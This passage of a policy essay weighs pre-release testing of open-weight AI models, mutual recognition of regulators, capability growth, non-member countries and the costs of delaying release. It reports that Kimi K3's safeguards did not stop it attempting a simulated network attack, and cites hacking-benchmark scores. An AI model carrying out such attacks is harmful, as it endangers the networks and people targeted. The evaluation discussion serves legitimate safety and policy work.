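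A test doesn't stop a release by itself, and this is the weakest point. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks. It completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Moonshot later released the weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms.

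The release wasn't necessarily a mistake. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious outcome on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best models reached it on an average of 20. The institutes had no agreed standard for deciding whether that was safe enough, and would have had no power to act on one.

Testing every model twice would also remove much of the reason to trust a foreign regulator. Countries could reserve the second test for the most capable open-weight models and use the regulator's grade to decide how thorough that test should be.

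### Too few releases to learn from

Most countries have too few airline accidents to show whether their regulators are any good, and an AI regulator that approves four open-weight models a year will provide far less evidence.

Suppose again that each release has a 2% chance of causing serious harm. Five years of approvals, or twenty releases, would still pass without harm about two times in three. To be 95% confident that the risk was below 2%, researchers would need to see about 149 harmless releases, which would take 37 years. Even then, the estimate would hold only if the models and the risk stayed the same, which they won't.

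A government therefore can't wait for an accident record before deciding which regulators to trust. It can test whether a regulator finds dangerous abilities planted in a model, and it can compare the regulator's past results with those of other institutes. Both methods measure skill at finding known dangers, so they leave doubt about whether the regulator would find dangers nobody has thought to plant.

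The lack of a record weakens the case for strict rules too. The 2% figure is invented, and if the real risk were one in 10,000 per release, seven exposed releases would have less than a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm. A three-month wait for every model would then be hard to justify. The right wait depends on how dangerous each model is, so a single wait would be too long for most models and perhaps too short for a few.

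### Models that improve faster than audits

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks.

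At that rate, task length would double ten times during a 36-month audit cycle, about a thousandfold increase. METR measures the length of tasks and not the harm that models can do, so this doesn't mean models would be a thousand times more dangerous. The trend may also slow. But auditors who approved a regulator's tests three years earlier would have learnt almost nothing about whether those tests suit the latest models.

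Rapid progress could also leave a regulator behind, much as Thailand's aviation authority fell behind when its industry grew faster than its staff. An AI regulator could keep all its evaluators and its whole budget, follow every procedure and still become inadequate within a year, with none of the usual warning signs. This is a good argument for recognition that expires, because to renew its recognition, a regulator would have to show that it had kept up, and nobody would need to prove that it had declined.

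Regulators get some warning, because open-weight models tend to follow closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, down from an earlier gap of six to ten months. Barry puts the gap for GLM-5.3 at six or seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

Institutes can therefore use today's closed models to prepare tests for the open-weight models that will appear in about half a year. That is enough time for a focused check of each regulator's tests, but not for a full aviation-style audit. The gap between closed and open-weight models has been shrinking, and an open-weight model may one day arrive before its closed equivalent.

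### Countries that stay outside

A scheme can't stop a release in a country that ignores it. Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models, and the United States has exempted its own from testing before release. If China and the United States both stayed out, the members could still face most of the danger even if they ran the scheme very well.

Members could restrict how their own companies use models from outside. The House chairmen recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions. This would protect those systems from flaws in the models, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from using the same models to attack them.

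Such restrictions can also look like protectionism. In Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), Chinese industry experts call the investigation politically driven and warn that limits on Chinese models would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, but the suspicion about motive has some basis, because the chairmen's report mixes security concerns with a plan to build up American competitors. A Chinese regulator would have good reason to doubt a trust grade from the same source. Assessors from several countries, using published criteria, would be more credible.

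Countries outside a scheme may have their own reasons to be cautious. The chairmen cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Its reasons may be commercial or strategic, but a restriction would also keep criminals from getting the weights. Z.ai voluntarily delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks with no treaty in place, although the American and Japanese institutes took longer than that to publish their results.

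A scheme that included only some of the leading countries could delay a dangerous ability by a few months, until a developer elsewhere published a similar model. That delay could help against hacking, because defenders can use the time to repair software. It would help less where defenders need years, as they might against a new biological weapon.

### What delay would cost

Developers who publish weights have good arguments for doing so. Anyone can study an open-weight model, adapt it to a local language or specialised job, and run it without sending private data to another company. A small company or university doesn't have to accept whatever price and conditions a few large developers set. In *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), even the chairmen leading the inquiry acknowledge that the Chinese models can offer competitive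 abilities, lower costs and more customisation.

Open models can also improve safety. Hugging Face, which hosts many of them, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its own systems involving OpenAI's models. According to Axios, safeguards on leading American models had stopped them from helping. Safeguards meant to stop attackers can therefore also hinder defenders. By its own count, Z.ai's models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them rated high or critical.

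Supporters of open release can also point out that earlier fears were sometimes exaggerated. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* uses the Kimi K3 results to suggest that the alarm may exceed the threat, and welcomes more open releases. Those results are reassuring about Kimi K3 but much less so about GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced a month later. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with about 32% for Kimi K3.

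A three-month wait would widen the gap between open and closed models. If open models are now four to seven months behind in hacking ability, the wait would put them seven to ten months behind, roughly where they were before the gap narrowed. This would mostly hurt users who can't afford closed models or can't send them their data. Companies that sell closed models would benefit, so regulators should be careful when those companies recommend a wait for everyone else.

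The wait would be fairer if it applied only to models that could do serious damage after someone had removed their safeguards and trained them further. Most open-weight models are too weak for that, and their developers could publish them immediately. Vetted defenders and researchers could have access to the remaining few during the wait, and developers should release the weights on a fixed date unless a test has found a specific danger. Without that date, a temporary check could become a permanent ban that no government had openly decided to impose.
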